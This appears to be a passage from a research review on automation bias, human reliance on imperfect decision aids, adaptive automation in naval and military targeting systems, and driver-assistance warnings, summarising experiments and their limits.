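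Accuracy fell more with the software that was right 80% of the time. People who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one, so improving the software can make its remaining errors more dangerous. The improvement can still be worthwhile because it leaves fewer errors. Suppose people decide correctly in 95% of cases when the software is right. When it is wrong, they decide correctly in 60% of cases with the less reliable version and 40% with the better one. Overall, they would be right 81% of the time with the less reliable software and 84% with the better one. But if a wrong decision kills people, a commander may care more about the cases in which the software and the person are both wrong.

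Professional experience does not remove the problem. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, tested controllers who had to detect conflicts between aircraft. The controllers found conflicts sooner and more accurately with reliable automation than without it, but their performance declined significantly when the automation was imperfect. Automation that missed conflicts seemed to do more harm than automation that gave false alarms, though the difference was marginal. The controllers also felt more confident about working without the automation when it was imperfect, so they had apparently noticed that something was wrong with it, but their performance still declined.

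Cummings (2004), in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, argued that time pressure can worsen automation bias, because people who have accepted a computer's solution tend not to look for information that contradicts it. She therefore advised against high levels of automation in military command, where conditions change quickly and no decision aid is perfectly reliable. She based her argument on earlier research, mostly in aviation, and did not run a new experiment.

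An experiment with pilots bears more directly on who should release a weapon. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested 12 pilots, with an average of 1,183 flying hours, in a simulator. They had to follow a flight path, respond to warning lights and gauges, and attack ground targets. Sometimes they did all of this by hand. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot released the weapon. Under full automation, the computer also released the weapon, and the pilot only watched.

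Hancock reports that pilots kept to the flight path better with partial automation than with none, and best with full automation. But they responded to the lights and gauges faster under partial automation, in which they released the weapon themselves, than under full automation (3.28 seconds on average, compared with 3.81). Neither form made these responses significantly faster or slower than flying by hand. Hancock takes his findings as support for leaving the release of weapons to the pilot. The evidence for this is thin, since pilots did better with partial automation on one task and with full automation on another, and both differences only just reached statistical significance.

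The targeting task could not settle the matter because the pilots made almost no mistakes in it. In each automated run, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last of six targets. Under full automation, all but one of the pilots noticed the error. But Hancock had told them beforehand that they would have to report how many targets the system had destroyed correctly, and each run lasted only six minutes. An operator who has watched thousands of correct choices may be less attentive. Hancock had also expected the pilots to find full automation more stressful, because they felt responsible for a weapon they did not control. Their ratings of stress and effort showed no such difference, perhaps because the runs were so short.

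### Why failures hurt more when the machine chooses

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) combined 18 experiments to examine how the benefits and risks of automation change as the machine takes over more of the task, because single experiments of this kind are too small to show this. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Automation counted as greater if it covered a later stage of the task, such as choosing rather than analysing, or did more within the same stage.

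The experiments measured performance in many different ways, so Onnasch and colleagues used rankings. For each experiment, they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently performance rank rises or falls as the degree of automation increases. It ranges from +1 (performance always rises) to −1 (it always falls).

| What the experiments measured | All experiments with data | Experiments that moved from analysis to choice |
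|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −0.34 | −0.90 |

More automation thus helped people while it worked and hurt them when it failed. Both effects were stronger in the six experiments that compared help with analysing the situation and help with choosing an action. Onnasch and colleagues' explanation is that people who have to choose an action must keep track of what is happening and why, and can use this knowledge when the machine stops, whereas people who are given the choice have less reason to keep track. Consistent with this, awareness of the situation tended to fall as automation increased (tau = −0.29), though individual experiments gave conflicting results.

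The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it appears, because only two of the six experiments seem to have tested a breakdown, with values of −0.82 and −1. The method uses ranks, so a tau of −1 means only that performance fell with each step, perhaps by very little. Most participants were students, although the few experiments with experts or air force personnel showed no clear difference.

A breakdown here means that the automation stops and the person has to do the task by hand, as when lane centring switches off in the middle of a bend. An analyst is more likely to face software that keeps working but gives a wrong answer. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, studies what happens when either failure occurs for the first time after a long period of correct operation. It links wrong advice to automation bias and missing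 advice to complacency. The distinction matters for design because an analyst can see from an empty screen that help is missing, while a wrong label looks the same as a right one. The experiments on wrong recommendations, such as the battlefield simulation, are therefore a better guide to targeting than the tau for breakdowns.

### How accurate an aid must be

People can perform worse with an unreliable aid than with none, even though they could ignore it. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed 20 studies of aids that diagnose a situation. They compared people's performance with and without each aid and plotted the difference against the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at about 70% reliability, below which people on average did worse with the aid than on their own. Reliability mattered more when people had other work to do at the same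 time, probably because busy people depend on an aid even if they know it is poor.

The 70% figure is an average over different tasks, so designers should not treat it as a constant. An aid that is right 75% of the time can help someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time but distract someone who would be right 95% of the time. "Reliability" can also mean several things. The hypothetical collision warning system was right in 99.9% of situations, although only about 9% of its warnings were correct. The FAA, the US aviation authority, had the same difficulty when it looked for an acceptable accuracy for software that predicts conflicts between aircraft, because the software's accuracy could be very high or very low depending on the method of analysis.

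The 60% accuracy reported for Maven's image recognition is below the threshold. If Wickens and Dixon's result applied to Maven, analysts who examined every image anyway would do better without the software. But the military uses it mainly to search images that nobody would otherwise have time to examine, and the 20 studies did not compare a mediocre aid with no search at all.

People adjust to the quality of an aid. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a meta-analysis of experiments, found that people were more likely to follow an alarm without checking it when a larger share of the aid's alarms was correct (regression coefficient 0.74). They also relied more on an aid's silence when silence more often meant that all was well (0.89). They seemed to adjust their checks more strongly to missed events than to false alarms, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p*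 = 0.08).

In Schuler's own experiments, participants looked for threats in a set of images while steering a marker on another screen. An aid indicated whether it had detected a threat, and participants could check for themselves, but each check took attention away from steering. Over time, they accepted some mistakes about threats to steer better, which raised their total score. An observer who saw only their unchecked decisions might have called them complacent, although they were responding sensibly to the scoring. A military unit that praises analysts for the number of candidates they process could produce the same behaviour even if nobody misjudged the software.

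### Telling people how reliable the aid is

People can be told how reliable an aid is instead of having to learn it from experience. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) tested this with an aid for soldiers who must avoid shooting their own side. Such aids send a signal to a target, and a reply from the target's transponder identifies it as a friend. Without a reply, the aid can only report "unknown", and the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken. In a simulation, 24 participants used aids of different reliability. The half who were told how reliable the aid was matched their reliance to its reliability better than the others did.

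People seem to find a statement about each case harder to use. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants sorted uncertain signals into two classes with an aid that gave its judgement and an estimate of how certain it was. The aid had a sensitivity (d′) of 3, good enough to classify about 93% of cases correctly on its own if both classes were equally common and it used the best threshold. People who worked with it performed close to the level predicted by the least efficient models of combining evidence from two sources. Pairs of humans combined their evidence much more efficiently. Like the workers who gave GPT-4o's answers too little weight, people using the aid erred mainly by neglecting it rather than by trusting it blindly.

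Schuler also compared two groups of 26 people, only one of which was told how likely the aid was to be right. That group adapted to the aid only slightly faster, since the other group could learn much the same thing from seeing the result after every decision. In targeting, where the result may arrive weeks later or never, the information could be more useful. It would have to be correct for the place and conditions in question, because analysts would not have the experience to correct it.

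### Explanations

Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people recognise bad advice. Online workers judged the tone of product reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Workers who saw explanations were more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

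Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) reported a more favourable result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Across five studies, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. Explanations made them less likely to follow wrong advice when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and that many explanations fail because reading them takes as much effort as solving the task.

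This would account for both results. A wrong path highlighted in a maze visibly runs into a wall, while a highlighted phrase in a review does not show whether the AI has understood the review. A literature review by Romeo and Conti (2025), which Kahn and colleagues cite, similarly found that the most effective designs encourage people to check the machine's output themselves, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For a candidate target, the original image and its date would probably help an analyst more than a paragraph of reasons, because the analyst could see immediately if the image was ten years old.

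### Deciding first and training with errors

Some designs require people to form their own opinion before they see the machine's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and two others meant to make people think about advice, comparing them with ordinary explanations in a nutrition task with 199 participants. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A commander who introduced such a procedure should expect complaints, and perhaps attempts to get around it.

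Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-ray images with an AI's findings shown either from the start or only after a provisional diagnosis. Those who made a provisional diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They did not take longer, which suggests that deciding first could suit an analyst who has to look at each image anyway. A driver cannot work this way, since a collision warning is useful only if it arrives before the driver has noticed the danger.

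The radiologists and the nutrition volunteers did not have a queue of urgent cases. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca, Gajos and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles with and without time pressure and found that the pressure changed which kinds of AI help worked best. A remedy that works without time pressure therefore needs to be tested again at the speed of actual use. The West Point experiment does not provide that test for the remedy of deciding before seeing the advice, because all the cadets did so.

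Operators can be trained with deliberate errors before they face time pressure. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who trained with a faultless aid. But the training did not eliminate complacency. Participants who checked too little did not always follow wrong advice, because they sometimes looked at just enough information to notice the error. None of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined included such training, so the combined results may overstate the risk for operators who have already seen their system fail.

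## Experiments on support that adapts to its user

Most of the aids in the experiments above gave the same kind of help throughout. An adaptive aid works in a loop. It measures something about the situation or the person, estimates how much help the person needs, changes the help, and measures again to see whether the change worked. No sensor measures a person's need for help directly, so the aid has to infer it from signs such as slow answers or a fast heartbeat. This inference takes time and may be wrong.

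Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, have worked on such aids for warships for about twenty years. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, two of them, de Greef and Arciszewski, compare the operator to an aircraft that gets lighter as it burns fuel, so its engine controller has to keep adjusting. The comparison makes the problem look easier than it is, because an aircraft loses weight slowly and predictably, while an operator's workload can double within a minute when several unknown aircraft appear on the radar.

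### What tells the system that a person needs help

Designers can choose among four main kinds of trigger, or combine them.

| Trigger | Example | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical event | An unidentified aircraft comes within a set distance of the ship | Almost none | Ignores how busy the person is, and works only for events the designers foresaw |
| Task performance | Answers take longer than usual | The system has to wait for enough answers | A slow answer may mean a hard case rather than an overloaded person |
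| Physiological signs | Changes in heartbeat, pupils or brain waves | The body reacts after the load has risen | Extra effort can look like overload although the person is coping |
| Model of workload | Many objects on the screen, several of them unidentified | None, and the model can look ahead | Describes an average person |

De Greef and Arciszewski distinguish local aiding, which helps with a single object that the operator has missed, perhaps because of a distraction, from global aiding, which takes over part of the work from an overloaded operator. Local aiding suits critical events. Automatic emergency braking is an example, since it responds to the closing gap and the lack of brake pressure, whatever the reason for the driver's failure to react.

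A system cannot judge an officer's performance by counting mistakes during a real operation, because nobody knows the right answers yet. De Greef and Arciszewski (2007), in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, used response time as the measure instead. Their system makes its own assessment of every ship and aircraft, alerts the officer when new evidence contradicts the officer's assessment, and times the response. One officer took 32.9 seconds on average over three practice scenarios, with a standard error of 3 seconds, so the system would step in whenever that officer took longer than 35.9 seconds.

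De Greef and Arciszewski then applied this rule to recordings of the same officer. In one scenario of about 25 minutes, the officer received 21 alerts, and seven of the responses took longer than the limit. No alert arrived during one stretch of more than seven minutes, so the system would have had no response times from which to judge the officer's state. The limit is also questionable because it is based on the standard error, which measures how precisely an average is known, and single responses vary far more than that. The standard error also shrinks as data accumulate. After four times as many alerts it would be about 1.5 seconds, and the system would treat almost any response slower than average as a sign of overload. De Greef and Arciszewski concluded that response times alone were not enough.

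Physiological signals can be measured continuously, even when the person has nothing to respond to. In *A Joint Human-Automation Cognitive System to Support Rapid Decision-Making in Hostile Environments*, Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2005) fitted participants in simulated infantry missions with sensors for brain waves, heartbeat and pupil size. Three gauges estimated workload. No gauge worked for everyone, so the system assumed a high workload if any gauge read high. This rule misses fewer overloaded people but gives more false alarms. If each gauge independently gave a false high reading 10% of the time, at least one would do so 27% of the time.

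In their first experiment, with 12 participants, other gauges estimated whether a soldier had taken in a radio message. The system repeated 72% of the messages that participants had failed to acknowledge, but also about 24% of those they had acknowledged. If soldiers missed one message in ten, only about a quarter of the repeats would be necessary. The share might be higher, since people sometimes acknowledge a message without understanding it. An unnecessary repeat takes only a few seconds, so a gauge of this quality can be good enough for repeating messages, but it would not be good enough to justify taking a weapon away from someone.

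De Greef and Arciszewski estimate workload without sensors on the person, using the number of ships and aircraft on the display and the number that are hard to identify. They tested the idea with 18 students, who rated their workload every 100 seconds while monitoring 9, 19 or 34 objects. The ratings rose with the number of objects, as expected, but the busier scenarios also had more hostile objects, so the experiment cannot show which of the two raised workload. The model can also predict workload, because the system can project each object's course and count how many will enter the operator's sector within the next few minutes.

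A second experiment casts doubt on the seemingly simpler method of asking people how busy they are. Four Dutch warfare officers and four assistants worked through scenarios of about 20 minutes. In the harder ones, which involved smugglers and a possible terrorist attack, they responded more slowly and left more objects unidentified, yet rated their workload no higher. They had apparently kept their workload comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting more risk elsewhere. One of them said afterwards that the rating should have been at the maximum for much of the time, because the work did not get done.

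### Why one threshold is not enough

Suppose an aid takes over part of a reviewer's work when the reviewer is busy more than 70% of the time, and hands it back below 70%. At 75%, the aid switches on and lowers the load to 60%. Because 60% is below the threshold, the aid switches off, the load returns to 75%, and the aid switches on again. This repeats even though the number of incoming cases has not changed. A more precise sensor would not prevent it, because the aid's help lowers the same load that determines whether it switches on.

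Two thresholds solve the problem if they are far enough apart. Let the aid switch on above 80% and off below 60%, and let it lower the load by 15 percentage points. A reviewer at 82% drops to 67% and keeps the help. The aid switches off only when the load with help falls below 60%, which means 75% without help, and that is still too low to switch it on again. The general condition is

upper threshold − lower threshold > reduction in load caused by the help.

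With thresholds of 80% and 70%, the reviewer in the example would lose the help at 67% and return to 82%, so the switching would continue. Measurements also fluctuate by chance, so the gap between the thresholds has to be somewhat larger than the formula requires. Designers can add a minimum time between changes or average the measurements over several minutes, but both make the system slower to respond to a real emergency.

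A wide gap has another drawback. Two reviewers who are both at 78% will have different support if one has just had a busy hour and the other a quiet one, so neither can tell from the current workload what the system will do next.

### What the system can change

The mildest adaptations change only how and when the user receives information. The system built by Dorneich and colleagues postponed unimportant radio messages and sent them to a tablet as text, and it replaced map reading with a vibrating belt that showed soldiers which way to turn. Targeting software could show an overloaded analyst only the dates and sources of the evidence, with the rest available in one click, and a car could sound its warning earlier.

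Other changes affect what the person gets to decide. Software can raise the score an object needs to appear on the list, show or withhold a recommendation, or take over a whole subtask such as identifying targets.

The naval system has four levels. At the lowest, the officer can press a key to see the machine's assessment of an object. At the second, the machine points out where its assessment differs from the officer's. At the third, it acts on its assessment but informs the officer, who can intervene. At the highest, it takes over the task entirely. The level can differ between objects, so the machine might handle the airliners while the officer handles the unknown aircraft.

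At the third level, unlike the second, the machine is allowed to act without the officer's consent. A system that changes level with workload can therefore go beyond decision support in busy periods, when the officer has the least time to notice what it is doing.

### Is adapting better than leaving the help on?

An adaptive aid both gives help and chooses when to give it, so comparing it with no aid can't show whether the timing matters. To test that, an experiment has to include a group that gets the same help without adaptation.

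Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested adaptive support with 16 young adults who supervised a drone and a ground robot in simulated five-minute missions. They had to identify 20 targets, with six seconds for each, direct the robot past obstacles, answer radio calls, and press a key whenever an icon on the map moved. Eight icons moved during each mission. Halfway through, software took over target identification in the static condition but not in the manual one. In the adaptive condition, it took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon moves.

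| Second half of the mission | Manual | Static aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Participants noticed about a third more icon moves with the adaptive aid than with the static one (the article gives the gain as 54% in one place and 34% in another). They also rated their workload lower. The difference on the questions was not statistically significant.

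Participants in the adaptive condition nearly always got the same help at the same moment as in the static condition. They flew 64 adaptive missions, four each, and the software took over in 60 of them, including every mission with a high workload. Tailoring therefore cannot explain why they did so much better in the adaptive condition, although Parasuraman and colleagues credit the aid's sensitivity to individual differences. Given the small group, the difference may be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that the aid helped, but weak evidence that adapting it to the user added to the benefit.

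The trigger was also crude because it used only four observations. A participant who normally notices 30% of the moves has a 35% chance of noticing at least two of the four and therefore getting no help. One who normally notices half has a 31% chance of noticing fewer than two and getting help by chance.

Another experiment tested whether it matters which part of the work the machine takes over. Sixty undergraduates operated a simulated ground robot while looking for armed people in its video and for changes on a map. One group heard a tone whenever the map changed, which reduced the load on vision, the sense this task used most. The other group had an aid that took over the driving, which was already easy. Each student worked both with the aid always on and with an adaptive version that switched on when the map became busier and off when it became quieter.

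Heart rate variability indicated a lower workload when the tone was adaptive, but a higher one when the driving aid was. The experimenters concluded that adaptation helps only if the automation supports the ability under most strain. But the students' own workload ratings did not show this pattern, and the students identified 50% of the map changes with the adaptive tone, compared with 60% when the tone was always on. They found slightly more armed people, though, when either aid was adaptive.

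The timing of the aid weakens the conclusion further. Busy and quiet periods mostly lasted six minutes, and the aid switched on or off three minutes after each change. This deliberate delay was meant to imitate the time a system needs to recognise overload. The aid was therefore on for exactly half of the busy time and half of the quiet time, so a timer that ignored the workload could have done as well. The experiment shows how a slow trigger can affect an adaptive system, but it hardly tested well-timed help.

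Dorneich and colleagues made a more informative comparison in one of their four experiments, testing the adaptive aid against a scheduler that timed radio messages at random. Twelve participants stood in a motion-capture laboratory with a rifle prop and kept running counts of friendly and enemy soldiers in their heads. The aid held back messages when the gauges showed that they were concentrating on the counts. Participants did over 150% better on these memory tasks with the aid than with the random scheduler, so the timing clearly mattered. The other three experiments compared the aid with no aid, so it is unclear how much the sensors contributed to their large improvements.

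The most realistic test took place in a simulated command centre of the Dutch navy. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (2010) reports that eight naval officers worked 60% more efficiently overall with the adaptive system, and 65% more efficiently in the more complicated scenarios, without negative side effects. But eight people are too few to rule out side effects, especially rare ones such as an officer overlooking a wrong identification by the machine.

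### Warnings that follow the driver's state

A car with a camera facing the driver could give early collision warnings only to drivers who look away, which would spare the others many false alarms. In the earlier example of a stationary lorry, the stopping-distance formula shows that a driver who reacts within 1.5 seconds needs a warning 3.2 seconds before the predicted collision. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react because they are looking at a phone needs it 4.2 seconds before.

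Mistaking a distracted driver for an attentive one is much more dangerous than the reverse. The warning comes a second late, and the car hits the lorry at about 76 km/h unless it brakes by itself. The opposite mistake makes the warning come a second early, which may annoy the driver. Cameras can also miss distraction because they measure where the eyes point, and a driver can stare at the road while thinking about something else. Adding warnings for drivers who seem distracted is therefore safer than removing them for drivers who seem attentive, although removing them would reduce false alarms more.

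Jamson, Lai and Carsten (2008), in *Potential benefits of an adaptive forward collision warning system*, adapted the timing of warnings to each driver's reaction time. In a simulator, 45 drivers used this system and one with fixed timing. Both systems made them safer, and the adaptive one was no better at preventing crashes. But drivers who liked risk and followed closely found it less irritating and stressful. This is an advantage if it keeps them from switching the system off, because such drivers are more likely to hit the car in front.

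Other systems react to the driver's state before any hazard appears. Donmez, Boyle and Lee (2007), in *Safety implications of providing real-time feedback to distracted drivers*, gave drivers in a simulator feedback when they looked away from the road too much, which helped them keep their attention on the road. Gaspar, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating driver drowsiness countermeasures*, tested drowsiness alerts with 72 young adults on a simulated night drive. Drivers who received alerts drifted out of their lane less often while drowsy than those who received none. As with the soldiers, a comparison with no alerts cannot show how much of the benefit depended on measuring drowsiness, because a tone every ten minutes might also have kept some drivers awake.

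### Who should hold the switch

Users of adaptable support always know why the help has changed, because they changed it themselves. But switching takes attention, and de Greef and Arciszewski expect that many overloaded users would neglect to do it. Their own experiment supports this view, because the officers did not report the workload that slowed them down.

*Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System for Invoking Automation* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006) compares two experiments. In one, participants' brain waves determined when the computer took over a tracking task, and in the other, participants decided for themselves. Those who decided for themselves reported a higher workload and were less aware of what their instruments showed. Because the experiments were separate, differences between the groups may have contributed to these results.

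A system can also propose a change and leave the choice to the user. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, tested this in a flight simulator, where participants had to strike three ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles. They flew without assistance, with an autopilot they could switch on, and with an AI that offered to take over but let them refuse. They missed 33% of strikes without assistance, 12.5% with the autopilot and 8.3% with the AI. Average workload on a scale of 20 was 14.4 without assistance, 13.4 with the autopilot and 12.6 with the AI.

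These results come from a pilot study and do not yet show that it is better to let a machine make the offer. The averages are consistent with as few as four participants. The difference may also be due to the AI's greater ability, since it could fly the aircraft to its next goal and the autopilot could not. And if participants flew the conditions in the order Paul and colleagues list them, they always used the AI last, when they had the most practice.

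### Limits agreed before the mission

Recent work at TNO moves some of these decisions away from busy periods. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of controls for a group of uncrewed naval boats, which began with two simple versions. In one, software proposes tasks and the operator selects among them. In the other, the operator sets goals, and the software creates and carries out the tasks. The operator can stop these tasks only after they have begun. Two naval experts tried both versions in a scenario with increasing time pressure and did not prefer either version throughout.

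The resulting design mixes the two. Software gathers and interprets the data and proposes ranked actions. Routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats apart, run automatically, while actions that affect safety or could escalate a conflict require approval. The crew sets these modes before the mission, when there is time to think, and can lock critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to automatic execution during the mission. The software can still adapt within these limits.

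This addresses much of the worry about a machine that gains authority as its operator gets busier. A faulty workload sensor could change who steers around a fishing boat, but not who approves an attack. However, one description of the design lets the software carry out a critical action only after human approval, while another also allows it after "the expiry of a visible time-to-veto interval". Under the second rule, an operator who is overwhelmed, distracted or dead approves every critical action by not responding, so the lock protects the human decision only if the software treats silence as refusal.

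### Software that learns when to advise

The triggers above follow rules that designers wrote. Software can also learn from records of earlier decisions when advice is likely to help. The effect of showing advice on accuracy is

gain = P(person wrong, AI right) × *s*₁ − P(person right, AI wrong) × *s*₂,

where P is the share of cases of each kind and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of those cases in which the advice changes the person's answer. Suppose that in difficult cases the AI could correct the person 12% of the time and mislead them 5% of the time, and that people follow it in half of the former cases and 40% of the latter. Advice then raises accuracy by 4 percentage points. If the AI could correct the person in only 2% of easy cases, with everything else the same, advice would lower accuracy by 1 point, and the software should say nothing.

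*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2023) presents a system that gives advice only when it predicts that the advice will improve the person's judgement. In a large online experiment, participants judged the risk that defendants would break the conditions of their pretrial release. They did better with this selective advice than with advice on every case.

Selective advice makes silence ambiguous, however. Silence from a collision warning system means that it has detected no hazard. If the system also stayed silent when it predicted that the driver would cope, a driver who relied on its silence would sometimes miss a hazard it had detected. An analyst has a similar problem with a list on which some entries carry no recommendation. Selective advice fits tasks in which the person has to examine every case anyway.

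In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used offline reinforcement learning to train software to choose between several kinds of help. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which action earns the highest reward in each situation. "Offline" means that it learns from recorded sessions instead of experimenting on its current users. In two experiments with 316 and 964 participants, people who used software optimised for accuracy made more accurate decisions than people with other kinds of AI support. Software rewarded for teaching people about the task succeeded only some of the time.

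The choice of reward would matter even more in a military headquarters. Software rewarded for fast decisions will learn which presentation makes analysts agree fastest, and that may well be the one that hides the doubts. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment with logic puzzles, the best kind of help also depended on the user. People who tended to follow the AI too readily used the kinds of help differently from the others, so a policy learned from one group under no time pressure may not suit a different group or a busier day.

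Paul and colleagues plan to use machine learning to predict whether the pilot or the machine should perform each task. They would also let the AI bypass the pilot's choice when there is very little time. Their experiment did not test this bypass, because participants could refuse every offer.

### Surprises, misreadings and lost help

Billings and Woods objected that changing systems are hard to predict. One reply is to announce each change, as Parasuraman and colleagues did with a spoken and a written message, but announcements also compete for attention. In a preliminary experiment without any aid, their participants noticed 35% of icon moves under ordinary conditions and only 13% when the robot had stopped and its status bar was flashing. A flashing notice that help has arrived could therefore make users miss the map change it was meant to help them with. A driver with two seconds to react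 has no time for a notice, so it makes sense to adapt only the timing of a collision warning and keep its sound the same.

A more serious objection is that the system may misread its user, because people in different roles behave differently for good reasons. In the naval experiment, warfare officers left more alerts unanswered than their assistants did, especially in the difficult scenarios. De Greef and Arciszewski attribute this to training, since officers learn to concentrate on threats and leave the easy cases to others. A system that counted unanswered alerts would have wrongly classified the officers as overloaded. It could combine several measures or learn what is normal for each person, but setting just the response-time limit for one officer already required three practice scenarios. That limit would be out of date after a change of role or a bad night's sleep.

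Help can also end at the wrong moment. If the vibrating belt had stopped as soon as a soldier's workload fell, the soldier would have been left in an unknown street without having followed the map. Dorneich and colleagues therefore kept the belt on until the soldier reached a safe destination. Their message system returned to normal only when the workload had fallen and the soldier had read all the postponed messages. Both kinds of help thus ended at a sensible point in the task rather than as soon as measured workload fell. The same rule would let an analyst finish a case before the software hands back a subtask. However, people then spend more time with the automation, which adaptive support was supposed to limit so they would not lose their skills.

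### When approvals train the system

An adaptive system that learns from its users' decisions can also drift, because it has influenced those decisions. For example, targeting software might lower the score required for its list when reviewers accept more than half of the entries, and raise it when they accept fewer. The rationale is that a high acceptance rate should mean the list is good.

In the illustrative target list, 16% of the entries were valid, and both reviewers accept 90% of those. The reviewer with separate information accepts 20% of the false entries, and so 31% of the whole list. The software correctly raises the required score and stops when about 43% of the entries are valid, because this reviewer then accepts half the list. The reviewer who sees only the same image accepts 60% of the false entries, and so 65% of the whole list. Because this is more than half, the software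 lowers the required score, which adds more false entries. This reviewer would accept 60% of a list that contained only false entries, so the acceptance rate never falls to one half, and the software keeps lowering the score until it lists everything. In practice, the longer list would also leave less time for each entry, which could make the reviewer accept even more.

Warning systems in cars could adapt in the opposite direction. A system that learned to warn later when a driver ignored its warnings would do so whether the driver had judged them to be false or had been too distracted to respond.

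Developers can break the loop by having the software learn only from verdicts it did not influence. For example, people who have not seen its scores could use newer information to judge a random sample of cases. Developers can also keep the thresholds fixed during operations and change them only after a test. Both remedies delay corrections, which is a problem when snow or a new kind of decoy has made the old settings wrong, but waiting for corrections based on facts is better than letting the software quickly adapt to the reviewer's habits.

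### How much comes from real operations

Hardly any of this evidence comes from operational use. In 2007 de Greef and Arciszewski wrote that no study had reported the use of adaptive automation in an operational setting, and their own later tests used simulated ships. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with AI agents and found that researchers often neglected adaptability. The review covered only journals and conferences on human-computer interaction, so it may have missed military research. The naval design of 2026 is still a concept, and only four experts have judged it. Armed forces may use adaptive support that they do not write about, but none of the published accounts of Maven reports an experiment with help that changes with the analyst's workload.

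Adaptive support is further ahead in cars, partly because regulators have begun to require systems that monitor the driver. Manufacturers already sell cars that respond when the driver is drowsy or looks away from the road, so millions of ordinary journeys could provide the missing evidence. To use it, researchers would need records of how the system had assessed the driver before a crash and how it had changed its warnings. Ordinary police reports don't include this information.

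## Simulator and test-track studies of drivers

Police reports seldom show where a driver was looking before a crash, when their hands reached the wheel, or what they expected the car to do. In a simulator or on a closed test track, researchers can stage the same emergency for every driver and measure gaze, hand movements and reaction time to a fraction of a second. This lets them distinguish a driver who never saw an obstacle from one who saw it and did nothing.

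In staged emergencies, though, mistakes harm nobody, participants know that researchers are watching, and most have used the system for about an hour rather than for months of commuting. Emergencies are also far more frequent than in real driving. In one simulator experiment described below, four of each driver's 24 lane changes were hazardous, whereas the hypothetical car in the earlier calculation met one emergency in 10,000 traffic situations. People who expect trouble probably respond faster, so these experiments may show drivers at their best, although the lack of real danger could make some of them careless.

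### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a car that steered itself and followed another car for 30 minutes without a fault. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary balloon car or a rubbish bag. The test car did not brake or give a warning. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

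Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the recordings in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and reported that 60 of the drivers had received classroom training and the other 16 written information. The researchers had told all of them to supervise continuously and to intervene when needed, giving objects in the lane as an example. Drivers who looked away too long or too often received reminders, and 30 of the 76 drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

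Drivers had just enough time to react. They could first see the object from a crest, about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the car in front then hid it until about 3 seconds before impact. According to the stopping-distance formula, a driver at 70 km/h then has about 1.9 seconds to start braking hard, and can start to swerve even later.

After the event, drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle it. The table gives median times, in seconds before the car reached the object.

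| | Low trust (26 drivers) | High trust (46 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First visible sign of surprise | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Driver starts to steer | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Drivers who crashed | 0 | 21 |

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, but the trusting drivers steered later. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act. Victor and colleagues conclude that a driver must understand the need to act, and that looking at the threat or holding the wheel is not enough.

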